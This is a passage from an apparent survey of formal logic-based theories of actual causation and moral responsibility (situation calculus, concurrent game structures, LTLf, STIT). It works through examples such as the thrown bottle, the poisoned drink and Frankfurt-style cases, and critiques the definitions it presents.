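The direct cause, or *primary cause*, is the last event that turned the outcome from false to true. The analysis then treats the success of that event as a new outcome and looks for its cause in the history before it. This repeats until the search reaches a condition that was true from the beginning.

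Suppose the robot picks up a sturdy dish, picks up a cup, cools the dish and drops the dish, which breaks.

| Condition to explain | Event that made it true for good |
|---|---|
| The dish is broken | Dropping the dish |
| The robot can drop the dish, and the dish would break | Cooling the dish |
| The robot can cool the dish, and would then be able to drop and break it | Picking up the dish |

Picking up the dish made the drop possible, and cooling the dish allowed the drop to have its effect. Picking up the cup did neither, so it is not in the chain. The chain never branches, because at most one event can be the last to make a condition true.

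The definition handles preemption. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy throws his, Billy's throw cannot be the direct cause of the breaking. It is not an indirect cause either, because it did not make Suzy's throw possible.

Its treatment of preconditions is more doubtful. In an example from *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, a power plant's cooling system fails, is repaired, and fails again. The second failure is the direct cause of the system being out of order. But a system must be working to fail, so the repair is also a cause, and it must be broken to be repaired, so the first failure is a cause too. The paper counts the repair as a cause because the second failure could not have occurred without it. But without the repair, the system would still have been out of order.

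The same pattern appears in the example of the driverless car and the gate that Ann opened, Ben closed and Cara reopened. If opening requires a closed gate and closing requires an open one, all three people caused the car to pass. Under Sarmiento and colleagues' definition, only Cara did. If the programmer instead allows people to press the "open" button at any time, the chain stops at Cara here as well. The chain depends heavily on which preconditions the programmer includes, but not on how a condition is worded.

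Because causal chains can run through choices, the account also applies to complicity. When John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat attacks Sam, John's tip is a cause of the harm if Pat needed it to act. Berreby and colleagues derive this only with an optional rule. The situation calculus definition implies it without an added rule, and has no separate enabling relation that a moral rule could use to treat John more leniently than Pat.

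Outcomes that were true from the start have no achievement cause, so here too the program cannot attribute the five workmen's survival to the agent at the switch. Batusov and Soutchanski define maintenance causes for such cases, but most later work, including all the extensions described below, deals only with achievement causes.

### Why a single sequence is too narrow

In a history of this kind, events occur one at a time. In the master's thesis *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, Karimian (2025) notes that the standard calculus can therefore model only agents who take turns.

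Representing simultaneous actions as a sequence changes which agents count as causes. In the firing squad case, the programmer must put one of the two simultaneous shots first. The prisoner is then dead before the second shot, so only the first rifleman counts as a cause. Overdetermination has become preemption, and which rifleman is cleared depends on an arbitrary choice of order. A sequence also poorly represents two people lifting a table that neither can lift alone.

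In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026) allow all agents to move at the same time, refining their account in *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (2025). Their models contain only one type of event, `tick(m1, ..., mn)`, in which each of `n` agents makes one move. Agents can see the current state and all past moves, but not what the others are choosing in the same step. A tick is possible if every move in it is legal for the agent making it, and the successor-state axioms specify what each combination of moves changes.

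The 2025 paper describes its proposal as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to handle simultaneous moves by several agents in a formal theory of action and causes. Sarmiento and colleagues' language already allowed such moves in 2022. The newer account adds a way to separate the moves within a step into sets that were each enough for the outcome.

### Two small stones or one large one

The main example is a variant of the bottle story. Suzy's stones are small, so she must hit the bottle twice to break it. Billy has a large stone and needs only one throw. Each of them can pick up stones, throw one, or do something else. They can pick up stones only when holding none, and can throw only when holding at least one. Suzy picks up both her stones in a single move. Under the bottle axiom, the bottle is broken after a tick if Billy throws, if Suzy throws and has thrown before, or if it was already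 broken.

| Time | Suzy's move | Billy's move | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Picks up her stones | Something else | Suzy is holding stones |
| 1 | Throws | Picks up his stone | Suzy has thrown once; Billy is holding a stone |
| 2 | Something else | Something else | Nothing |
| 3 | Throws | Throws | The bottle breaks |

The original definition already applies to this story if we treat each tick as a single event. The tick at time 3 is the direct cause. It was possible only because both children were holding stones, which became true at time 1. The tick at time 1 was possible only because Suzy had picked up her stones at time 0. The chain contains the ticks at times 0, 1 and 3 and correctly leaves out time 2, but it also includes whatever else Billy was doing at time 0, which had nothing to do with the bottle.

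To remove such moves, Karimian and colleagues introduce a move called `wait`, which is always legal and has no effects. They take the tick that directly caused the outcome and replace some of its moves with `wait`. If the outcome still occurs and lasts, the remaining moves were sufficient. A sufficient set is minimal if replacing any more of its moves would make it insufficient. The search then continues backwards, looking only for what made this smaller set of moves possible and effective.

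At time 3, either throw is enough, since Suzy has already hit the bottle once. There are thus two minimal sets, and each is the end of its own chain:

- Suzy picks up her stones at time 0, throws at time 1 and throws again at time 3.
- Billy picks up his stone at time 1 and throws at time 3.

Of the eight moves in the story, five belong to at least one chain. The other three, Billy's move at time 0 and both moves at time 2, are irrelevant. No chain contains both throws at time 3, because a set containing both would not be minimal.

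These chains resemble the sufficient sets of the NESS test. Billy's and Suzy's chains are each complete without the other person's actions. The method also works for votes. If a candidate needs six votes and receives seven, there are seven minimal sets of six, and each voter belongs to some of them.

A minimal set can contain moves by more than one agent. The 2025 paper changes the outcome to "the bottle is broken and Suzy has thrown at least once". In one of the chains for this outcome, Billy's throw at time 3 breaks the bottle, and the step at time 1 needs both Suzy's first throw and Billy picking up his stone. This kind of account could therefore represent the two people lifting a table.

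A second story tests preemption. Both children pick up their stones at time 0, Suzy throws at times 1 and 2, and Billy throws at time 3. Suzy's second throw breaks the bottle, and Billy's throw is not part of any causal chain. The 2025 paper reached the same result with a faulty axiom that omitted the clause that keeps a broken bottle broken. Under that axiom, the bottle became whole again at any step in which nobody broke it. The error did not change the result only because Billy threw immediately after Suzy. If he had waited one step, the bottle would have been whole again and his throw would have been the direct cause. The 2026 version adds the missing clause.

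### Two gaps in the definition

The test for sufficiency has a flaw that the bottle stories do not reveal. After replacing some moves with `wait`, it replays the rest of the history exactly as it happened, and every later move must still be legal. Suppose the following happens instead:

| Time | Suzy's move | Billy's move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Something else | Picks up his stone |
| 1 | Picks up her stones | Throws, and the bottle breaks |
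| 2 | Throws | Something else |

Billy broke the bottle by himself. But if Suzy waits at time 1, she has no stone to throw at time 2, so the replayed history is impossible and Billy's throw alone fails the test. The smallest set that passes contains both moves at time 1. Under this test, Suzy's picking up her stones is therefore part of the cause of a breakage that happened at the same moment.

If the record had ended at time 1, only Billy's moves would have been causes. The later throw changed nothing about the bottle, yet it altered the causes of an earlier event. This contradicts a theorem in the paper that a chain stays the same for as long as the outcome lasts. The obvious repair is to also replace later moves with `wait` if they have become illegal.

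The printed formula for sufficiency also mistakenly omits the requirement that the replayed history contain the reduced set of moves. If the formula is read literally, a set in which everyone waits would always pass. The accompanying explanation makes the intended meaning clear, and the published results follow from that meaning.

The other gap, the omission of bystanders, is deliberate. Suppose a child in the water drowns at any step in which nobody pulls her out, and two bystanders do something else. She still drowns if both their moves are replaced with `wait`, so the minimal set contains no moves and the causal chain includes no agents. Karimian and colleagues hold that doing nothing is not an actual cause, and they deal with bystanders through a separate notion of responsibility that depends on what an agent could have avoided.

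### When the result of an action is uncertain

In all these models, a given set of moves has only one possible result. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025; first released in December 2024) drops this assumption for sequences of single actions. Each agent action now includes a reaction from the environment that the agent does not control and may not know.

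In one example, a robot sends a message, moves through two risky places, and then reaches a safe one. Entering a risky place may make the robot vulnerable, and once vulnerable it can no longer communicate. Someone later finds that the robot has become vulnerable but does not know where that happened.

| At the first risky place | At the second risky place | Causes of the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
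| Becomes vulnerable | Either result | The first move |
| Stays safe | Becomes vulnerable | The second move directly, the first indirectly |
| Stays safe | Stays safe | None; ruled out, because the robot is vulnerable |

An action *certainly causes* the outcome if it is a cause in every version of the story in which the outcome occurs, and *possibly causes* it if it is a cause in at least one. The first move is a certain cause, but the second is only a possible cause because the robot may already have been vulnerable. Neither sending the message nor making the last move is a possible cause.

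The distinction is useful for investigators, who often know what people did but not how the world responded. However, the first move counts as a certain cause only because of the rule about preconditions. In the second row of the table, that move only took the robot to the place from which it made the harmful move. If the model counted this as enabling, both moves would be merely possible causes. The definitions also ignore probability, so a move that was almost bound to do harm can have the same status as one that was very unlikely to do so.

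The number of versions grows exponentially with the number of uncertain actions, so considering every version, as Khan and colleagues did in an earlier paper with a fourth researcher, quickly becomes impractical. In the newer paper, they extend regression to questions about causes, so that a program can shorten the sequence by one action at a time and work with more compact formulas.

### Removing the beginning of the story

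The achievement cause does not use the but-for test. Liu and Belle wanted a simpler definition that does, and theirs requires no repeated search. For a given history, the cause is the shortest opening stretch that meets two conditions:

1. If one removes that stretch, and also any later actions that have thereby become impossible, the outcome does not occur.
2. The outcome is true at the end of the stretch and remains true until the end of the history.

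They prove that this stretch always contains the whole achievement chain. It can also contain other actions. In one example, the robot picks up a fragile object C, drops it, and then picks up another object D. The outcome is "C is broken or the robot is holding D". The achievement chain consists of picking up C and dropping it, since the outcome is true from then on. But without those two actions, the robot still picks up D, which is enough for the outcome. The counterfactual cause must therefore include all three actions.

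Liu and Belle acknowledge that their definition has trouble with preemption and includes competing causes regardless of their order. If Suzy breaks the bottle and Billy then throws a rock that would have broken it, the definition counts both throws as part of the cause. Liu and Belle point out that the latest version of the Halpern–Pearl definition gives a similar answer when the model leaves out the order of events.

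The results are stranger when the competing causes have several steps. Suppose the robot picks up C, drops it, picks up the sturdy object D, cools it and drops it, and the outcome is "C or D is broken". The cause consists of the first three actions. It includes picking up D, because otherwise the robot could not have gone on to break D, but it excludes cooling and dropping D. The researchers accept that this seems counter-intuitive and do not claim their account is better than others.

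The containment theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because any stretch that meets the second condition must reach at least as far as the direct cause, and everything else in the achievement chain happened earlier. The newer definition can discard irrelevant actions only from the end of a history. If the robot picks up D first and then picks up and drops C, the definition counts picking up D as part of the cause of C's being broken, even though that action was irrelevant. The older definition is more informative for an investigator who wants to know which agents contributed.

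Liu and Belle's treatment of impossible actions is still useful. When an action is removed from a history, they also remove the later actions that depend on it, instead of declaring the whole history impossible. The same step would keep Suzy's late throw from making her a cause of the breakage in the story where Billy broke the bottle alone.

### Causes that take time to work

Under the other definitions, an outcome becomes true as soon as its direct cause occurs, which is not how temperatures and water levels behave. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) deals with quantities that change continuously between events. Its main example is a nuclear plant whose core starts at −50 degrees. The core heats by 35 degrees a second if a pipe has ruptured, 55 if the cooling system has failed, and 100 if both have happened.

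| Second | Event | Core temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The pipe ruptures | −50 |
| 15 | The cooling system fails | 300 |
| 20 | Someone measures the radiation | 800 |
| 26 | Someone repairs the pipe | 1,400 |

The outcome is a core temperature of at least 1,000 degrees, reached at second 22. The last event before that is the radiation measurement, which had no effect on the temperature, so choosing the last event would give the wrong cause. A program that recorded only the temperature at the start of each situation would also get the cause wrong. It would record 800 degrees after the measurement and 1,400 after the pipe repair, and identify the repair as the cause.

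Applying the new definition starts with finding the interval between events in which the outcome became true and stayed true. The next step is to identify what drove the change during that interval, which here was the combination of a ruptured pipe and a failed cooling system. The failure of the cooling system at second 15 brought about this combination, so it is the primary cause.

The cooling failure is the primary cause because it came second, not because it was more important. By second 26, the core would have reached only 685 degrees without the cooling failure and only 555 without the rupture, so each was necessary for the outcome. If the events had occurred in the opposite order, the rupture would have been the primary cause. Tracing the combination back further would show the rupture as an indirect cause, but the paper covers only primary causes.

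The same would be true of two factories that discharge waste into a lake at a steady rate. If pollution passes the threshold while both are discharging, the factory that started later is the primary cause, even if the other has contributed far more waste. A model of this kind can represent amounts, but dividing the cleaning costs fairly would still require more than identifying the primary cause.

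The paper also links its definition to a modified but-for test. Removing the primary cause alone may not prevent the outcome. If nobody had repaired the pipe until second 40, the rupture would have heated the core to 1,000 degrees by second 35 even with a working cooling system. The test therefore replaces the primary cause, and any event whose contribution it preempted, with events that have no effects. After these replacements, either the outcome no longer occurs or the rest of the history is no longer possible. When all changes are instantaneous, a preempted event can only come after the event that preempted it, but with continuous change it can come first, as the rupture does here.

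## Whether the outcome could have been avoided

A causal chain shows how an outcome came about, but not whether anyone could have avoided it. For this reason, Berreby and colleagues call the causal relations in their 2018 model "blind". Their example is assisted suicide. If someone gives a terminally ill patient a fatal drug, the chain from the drug to the death is the same as in a murder by poison. People usually judge assisted suicide less harshly, and Berreby and colleagues say this is because the patient would have died anyway. That can't be the full explanation, since it leaves out the patient's consent. But the illness does seem to matter, and it is not part of the chain. To take it into account, a program has to examine how events could have gone otherwise.

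### Four checks on a choice

The 2018 model has four checks for whether an outcome could have been avoided. Each takes a choice, meaning an action or an omission, and an outcome that the causal record already links to it. Three of the checks consider every scenario that matches the real one up to the moment of the choice. After that moment, people may do anything possible. WITH is the set of these scenarios in which the agent makes the same choice, and WITHOUT is the set in which the agent makes the opposite choice.

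| Check | Question | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | Would the outcome have failed to occur if only this choice had been different? | The outcome does not occur in the one scenario that reverses this choice and keeps all other actions that remain possible |
| Cruciality | Was this choice the only way to reach the outcome? | No WITHOUT scenario contains the outcome |
| Extrinsic necessity | Was the outcome unavoidable even without this choice? | Every WITHOUT scenario contains the outcome |
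| Elicited necessity | Did this choice make the outcome unavoidable? | Every WITH scenario contains the outcome |

Let OUT be the set of scenarios in which the outcome occurs at some time from the choice onwards, and NOT_OUT the set in which it never does. The last three conditions are then:

```
cruciality:           WITHOUT ∩ OUT     = ∅
extrinsic necessity:  WITHOUT ∩ NOT_OUT = ∅
elicited necessity:   WITH    ∩ NOT_OUT = ∅
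```

The remaining combination, WITH ∩ OUT, is never empty because it contains the real scenario. If the choice prevented an event, the "outcome" is that the event does not occur.

Berreby and colleagues illustrate cruciality with the example of a man who starts using drugs. If his doctor was the only person who could have noticed and stopped it early, the doctor's choice is crucial. If any one of his relatives could have done so, no single relative's choice is crucial. Berreby and colleagues leave open what this implies for blame. The relatives might share the blame, or they might have failed more badly as a group because the man was easier to help.

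Their example of elicited necessity is a cook who lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can get into the kitchen, so that a fire is certain. A cook who expects the next baker to turn the oven off has not made the fire certain, even if the baker never arrives. In general, they expect extrinsic necessity to reduce an agent's responsibility and the other three properties to increase it.

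### The driver in the wreck

To run the checks, the program builds a tree of simulations. The real story, `s0`, is the root. For each choice in it, the program adds a simulation in which that choice is reversed and everyone's other actions stay the same, unless the reversal has made them impossible. Nobody takes any new opportunities the reversal creates. The program then does the same for later choices in these simulations until it has covered every combination. The digits in a simulation's name are the times of the reversed choices.

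In the paper's example, Paul finds an injured driver in a car wreck. He gives first aid at time 1, takes the driver to safety at time 2 and calls for help at time 3, and the driver recovers fully. If Paul doesn't call, the driver recovers only partially, but muscle rehabilitation then becomes possible and can complete the recovery.

| Simulation | Reversed choices | What Paul does | Result for the driver |
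|---|---|---|---|
| `s0` | None | First aid, safety, call | Full recovery |
| `s1` | First aid | Nothing | Death |
| `s2` | Safety | First aid | No recovery |
| `s3` | Call | First aid, safety | Partial recovery |
| `s35` | Call, then rehabilitation | First aid, safety, rehabilitation | Full recovery |

Only five of the sixteen combinations of four yes-or-no choices are possible here, because most of the steps depend on earlier ones. When the choices are independent, the number of simulations doubles with each additional choice.

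The next table applies the checks to the driver's full recovery. The last two rows use `s35` as the real story because `s0` includes no rehabilitation.

| Choice | Counterfactually valid | Crucial | Recovery extrinsically necessary | Makes recovery certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First aid | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Taking the driver to safety | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Calling for help | Yes | No | No | Yes |
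| Rehabilitation (in `s35`) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Not calling (in `s35`) | No | No | Yes | No |

Calling for help is not crucial, because the driver also recovers fully in `s35`, but it makes the recovery certain, since `s0` is the only scenario that contains the call. First aid is crucial, because the driver dies without it, but it does not make the recovery certain, since Paul could still have abandoned the driver afterwards. A program that used only the but-for test would treat the two choices alike.

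In `s35`, Paul's not calling leads to the full recovery by way of the partial one, although the full recovery would have been certain if he had called. Berreby and colleagues say that someone who makes such a choice might even be trying to avoid the outcome, and that their responsibility for it is debatable.

The program would not run all these checks, because it tests only pairs that the causal record links, and enabling is not transitive. First aid enables Paul to take the driver to safety, but the record links first aid to the recovery only if the programmer either makes one of first aid's effects, such as "the driver is stable", a precondition of recovering, or includes the optional rule for complicity.

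The tree also gives Paul only one chance at each step. In the 2018 model, an omitted action soon becomes possible again, so Paul might still take the driver to safety at time 4. Doing so at time 2 would then not be crucial. To get the published tree, the programmer needs facts that close each opportunity.

### Which results can occur together

Some combinations of the first three checks are impossible. If a choice is crucial, no scenario without it contains the outcome, and this includes the scenario that reverses only that choice. A crucial choice is therefore always counterfactually valid. If a choice is counterfactually valid, at least one scenario without it lacks the outcome, so the outcome is not extrinsically necessary. This leaves four combinations:

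| Crucial | Counterfactually valid | Extrinsically necessary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Paul's first aid |
| No | Yes | No | Paul's call for help |
| No | No | No | One of two riflemen who fire together |
| No | No | Yes | Giving a fatal drug to a patient who will soon die |

The riflemen fall between the call and the drug, because reversing one shot would not have saved the prisoner, but reversing both would.

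Elicited necessity is independent of these three properties. Berreby and colleagues are most interested in how it combines with extrinsic necessity. If an outcome was avoidable before the agent's choice and unavoidable after it, the agent has imposed the outcome and bears more responsibility for it. If the outcome was unavoidable with or without the choice, the agent bears less responsibility.

### "Someone else would have done it"

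These checks do not depend on predictions about what other people would have done. In the story where Suzy breaks the bottle and Billy only stands by, reversing her throw leaves Billy still not throwing, so the bottle survives. Her throw is therefore counterfactually valid, although it fails the usual but-for test, which assumes Billy would have thrown instead. Her throw is not crucial, though, because Billy *could* have thrown.

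The same feature rules out the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. Berreby and colleagues' example of extrinsic necessity is someone who picks up money from the floor when another person would otherwise have taken it. Their own definition excludes this case, because taking the money is a choice and so there is a scenario in which everyone leaves it alone. They also discuss a member of a criminal gang who commits a murder and argues that another member would have done it. They think we should still condemn him, and treat the case as one where necessity is not enough of an excuse. But if the other members are agents in the model, the death was not extrinsically necessary. The definition handles these cases better than their discussion does, since other people's willingness to do the same wrong should not free anyone from blame.

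An outcome is extrinsically necessary only if it follows whatever anyone chooses, as with death from an incurable illness. The result depends on how much time the model covers, because the check counts the outcome if it occurs at any time after the choice. Everyone dies eventually, so in a model that ran for long enough, every death would be extrinsically necessary, including that of a healthy murder victim. A programmer can avoid this by defining the outcome as death before a certain date.

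The program can also give the wrong result when people act simultaneously. It identifies each reversal by its time, on the assumption that only one choice is possible at a time. If two riflemen fire together, it creates one simulation in which neither fires. The prisoner survives in that simulation, so both shots pass the but-for test, although neither should under the definition.

### Making it happen and letting it happen

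Berreby and colleagues show that two of the checks together yield *active responsibility*, a notion from another branch of logic. An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if the agent's choice makes it certain and it was not extrinsically necessary, that is, inevitable anyway. By this definition, calling for help makes Paul actively responsible for the driver's recovery, but giving first aid does not.

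The definition comes from *STIT logic*, which analyses statements of the form "the agent sees to it that something is so". *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) pairs active responsibility with *passive responsibility*, in which an agent lets something happen that it could have prevented. LTLf is a logic for describing finite histories with words such as "eventually" and "always". Both kinds of responsibility are forms of *strategic responsibility*, which depends on what an agent could have ensured or avoided by choosing otherwise.

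The 2018 checks apply to single choices, whereas these definitions apply to strategies. The agent's strategy, P, specifies what the agent will do after every possible course of events. The environment's strategy, W, specifies how the environment responds to the agent. Together they determine one history, `play(P, W)`.

```
active:   play(P, W) has the outcome for every possible W, and
          play(P2, W2) lacks it for some P2 and some possible W2

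passive:  for some possible W, play(P, W) has the outcome, and
          play(P2, W) lacks it for some P2
```

Paul's first aid alone does not ensure the recovery, but his whole plan of first aid, safety and a call does, so he is actively responsible for the recovery under that plan.

De Giacomo and colleagues also distinguish two strengths of passive responsibility. The definition above is the weak form. For the strong form, the alternative P2 must also avoid the outcome in every environment in which P avoids it. An agent with strong passive responsibility has no excuse, because another strategy would have been at least as good at avoiding the outcome in every case and better in this one. Their example is an agent looking after a plant that the rain might also water:

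| Outcome | Weather | Agent's plan | Active | Weak passive | Strong passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant gets water at least once | May rain | Water in the morning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plant gets water at least once | May rain | Never water | No | No | No |
| Plant gets water at least once | Certain to rain | Water in the morning | No | No | No |
| Plant gets water never, or more than once | May rain | Never water | No | Yes | No |
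| Plant gets water never, or more than once | May rain | Water day and night | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row shows why the strong form is useful. If it never rains, the plant dries out, and watering it once would have prevented that. But the agent has an excuse for not watering, because if it had rained once, watering the plant as well would have been too much. The agent has no excuse for watering the plant day and night, because that is too much water in any weather.

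### Before and after the act

De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish *anticipation*, which is determining what an agent could become responsible for when it chooses a plan, from *attribution*, which is determining what it is responsible for after the fact. They follow *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023), which defines both for agents that have only partial information about the initial state. Anticipation and attribution give the same answer for active responsibility, because the plan ensures the outcome in every environment. For passive responsibility, anticipation covers every possible environment, while attribution covers only those consistent with what happened.

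An agent usually has to risk weak passive responsibility, because there is rarely a plan that does at least as well as every other plan in every environment. But it can always avoid anticipating strong passive responsibility by choosing a plan that no other plan strictly improves on. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh responsibility against other goals, such as a driver who balances travel time against the penalty for a collision.

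De Giacomo and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the computation time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the environment's description, but only polynomially with the size of the agent's strategy.

Under the definition of attribution, an agent can, surprisingly, be passively responsible for an outcome that would have happened anyway. Suppose the agent waters the plant in the morning and it rains in the afternoon. The agent is passively responsible, in both the weak and the strong sense, for the plant getting water at least once, even though the rain would have watered it. This is because the definition requires only some environment strategy that fits the history, and one such strategy is "rain in the afternoon only if the agent waters the plant". Under that strategy, the plant would have stayed dry if the agent had done nothing.

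The programmer cannot rule out such contrary weather and still leave open whether it rains. A description of the environment restricts which histories are possible, and ordinary weather could also produce every history that the contrary weather produces. The definition therefore cannot express that it would have rained regardless, which is what an investigator would want to know.

### Being able to guarantee a different outcome

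Some researchers use a stricter test of whether an agent could have prevented an outcome. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) and *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), an agent is responsible only if it had a strategy that would have *guaranteed* prevention whatever the other agents did. The first paper describes a collision between a car and the lorry behind it at a yellow light. The lorry is so heavy that its driver could not have prevented the collision by braking, so he is not responsible.

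That verdict is reasonable, but the same standard can excuse someone whose help was all that was missing. Suppose two passers-by, Ann and Ben, can free someone only by lifting a beam together, and each decides without seeing what the other does. Ann tries to lift it and Ben walks away. Ben could not have guaranteed a rescue, since Ann might have walked away too, so he is not responsible under this standard. But if we take Ann's action as given, he could have saved the victim by helping her lift.

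A group can often guarantee an outcome that no member could guarantee alone. In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) count a group as responsible if it could have avoided the outcome given what its members knew, and no smaller group within it could have done so. In their example, four leaders drop pills into a king's wine. N has 1 gram of a poison and E has 3, while W has 3 grams of an antidote and S has 5. A gram of either substance neutralises a gram of the other, and 4 leftover grams of either are fatal. N and E drop their pills first, then W and S drop theirs, which leaves 4 grams of antidote and kills the king.

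No leader could have saved the king alone. N and S could have done so together by both holding back, because the others' pills leave at most 3 grams of either substance. E and S could have done the same. W and S are also a responsible group, since W could have dropped his pill while S held back. N and W are not a responsible group, because they don't know what E will do and so have no strategy they can rely on. If they both hold back and E drops his pill, the king survives, but if E holds back too, S can still kill the king with 5 grams of antidote. The fourth responsible group is N, E and W, who could have saved the king together, with E dropping his pill and the other two holding back.

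*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) considers a complementary notion called *seeing to harm*. When agents act in turn, an agent sees to a harm by removing the last possibility of a harmless outcome. The cook with the locked kitchen is an example. At most one agent in any sequence of decisions can be responsible in this way, because the last possibility can disappear only once. Agents who acted earlier are not responsible in this sense, even if they left very few harmless possibilities.

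### Combining choices with causal chains

None of these strategic definitions covers how the outcome actually came about, so Karimian and colleagues combine them with the causal chains of the situation calculus. In one of their examples, a patient dies while a doctor is absent. The doctor could have prevented the death, but doing nothing is not a cause in their theory, so the doctor is strategically responsible without having causally contributed. In the other, one prison guard loads a gun and another uses it to shoot an inmate. The guard who loaded the gun is causally responsible because loading it is part of the causal chain.

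The loaded gun example does not quite separate causal contribution from strategic responsibility. If the gun would have stayed empty without the first guard, that guard could have prevented the death and is strategically responsible too. An agent can contribute causally without being strategically responsible only if a backup would have produced the outcome anyway. Karimian and colleagues give a longer example with such a backup.

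Two killers each add half of a lethal dose to a drink. In the next step, a waiter serves it to the victim. If the waiter had not, the second killer would have served it one step later. A guard could have intervened but does something else throughout. The outcome is an attempted murder, which occurs when someone serves the fully poisoned drink and the guard does not intervene.

The definitions apply to groups of one or more agents:

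- A group has *passive strategic responsibility* if the outcome occurred and, at some earlier point, the group had a strategy that would have avoided it, given the strategies that everyone else was following.
- A group has *causal responsibility* if every member made a move that belongs to the same minimal causal chain.
- A group has *combined responsibility* if it has both.

| Group | Causal | Passive strategic | Combined |
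|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No | No |
| The guard | No | Yes | No |

The example proves that neither kind of responsibility implies the other. Karimian and colleagues also define active responsibility for groups. Under this definition, an agent is responsible if it belongs to a smallest group that could force the outcome whatever everyone else did. The killers alone are not such a group, because the guard could have stopped them.

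These definitions have no equivalent of the contrary weather, because the modeller specifies what everyone else would have done. But an investigator needs evidence of what they would have done. The second killer did not serve the drink, which is equally consistent with his having a backup plan to serve it and with his having no such plan. If he had none, the waiter could have prevented the attempted murder by not serving the drink, and she would have combined responsibility. Karimian and colleagues say the verdict on her fits her role as an innocent bystander, but their model clears her because of the second killer's plan and does not represent her ignorance of the poison.

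Groups can also include people who do not belong in them. The first killer and the waiter have combined responsibility because both contributed to the same chain and the killer could have refrained. The researchers note that their passive definition does not require groups to be minimal, and they recommend focusing on those that are. This would remove the waiter and replace the pair of killers with each killer separately, since either could have prevented the outcome by withholding half the dose.

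Overdetermination causes a more serious problem. In their own bottle story, either of the two final throws would have been enough to break the bottle. Suppose each child would have thrown regardless of what the other did. Then neither could have saved the bottle alone, so neither has passive responsibility individually. Together they could have saved it, but their throws belong to different minimal chains, so the group lacks causal responsibility. Nobody therefore has combined responsibility for the broken bottle. One possible repair is to let members of a group contribute through different chains, as long as each member belongs to at least one.

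### Frankfurt's objection

All these strategic definitions imply that people are not responsible for what they could not have avoided. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against this principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), where he stated it as the claim that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. Several of the papers nevertheless associate the principle with him. Karimian and colleagues do so, and *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* calls it his definition of responsibility.

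Frankfurt began with a case in which Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics and acts only out of fear, the threat excuses him. But if he acts on his original decision and the threat plays no part, Frankfurt thought he was just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though he would otherwise have given in to the threat.

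A defender of the principle can reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changed the story. A man called Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but everything happened as it would have without Black, so Frankfurt saw no reason to excuse him. In his view, a lack of alternatives excuses people only if it is the sole reason they acted.

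The second killer in the poisoning story has a role like Black's. Suppose the waiter knows about the poison and serves the drink because she wants the victim dead. The second killer would serve it if she didn't, so the waiter could not have prevented the attempted murder. Under the definition, she therefore lacks combined responsibility, just as the innocent waiter does. This is hard to accept, because being unable to prevent the attempt is a poor excuse for a waiter who knows about the poison.

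Frankfurt's objection is less serious for the 2018 checks, because Berreby and colleagues treat extrinsic necessity as tending to reduce responsibility rather than ruling it out. But their verdict depends on how the programmer represents Black. If he is a machine that automatically brings about the outcome whenever Jones refrains, the outcome is extrinsically necessary. If he is a person, he might choose not to intervene, so the outcome is not extrinsically necessary and Jones's action is even counterfactually valid. Yet Jones seems no less responsible when Black is a machine than when he is a person.

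The 2018 model also cannot represent Black's control over Jones's own decision. In that model, agents can omit any action they can perform, so Black can ensure the result only by other means. The model therefore assumes a position that philosophers dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), some defend the principle by arguing that nothing counts as an action unless the agent had an alternative. A standard objection is that an addict who takes a drug because of an irresistible urge still seems to be acting.

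Other defenders argue that it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid. They also point out that we ordinarily excuse people who act under brainwashing or severe compulsion. Opponents reply that such people usually lack other capacities too, and that this lack might be what excuses them.

Some replies focus on Black, who must rely on some early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a twitch of the face. Carl Ginet argues that Jones is responsible only if he could have prevented that sign, in which case he had an alternative. Loutensock, in *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, objects that this assumes responsibility requires alternatives, which is the point in dispute. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* rejects Frankfurt's argument from a position close to his own. Its author is a compatibilist, who thinks people can be free and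 responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do, but considers stories like Black's a bad way to defend that view.

The encyclopedia notes that the principle looks different when it concerns consequences or omissions instead of actions. It is more convincing for omissions. Suppose a lifeguard sees a swimmer drowning and stays in his hut out of laziness, unaware that someone has locked the door. He deserves blame for not trying, but it would be odd to hold him responsible for the death. He did nothing to cause it, so he could be responsible only if he could have prevented it, and he could not. The knowing waiter, by contrast, did contribute causally. This suggests that a program should check that people who did nothing had an alternative before holding them responsible, but should not require this of everyone in the causal chain, as combined responsibility does.

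## Structural equations, and degrees and shares of responsibility

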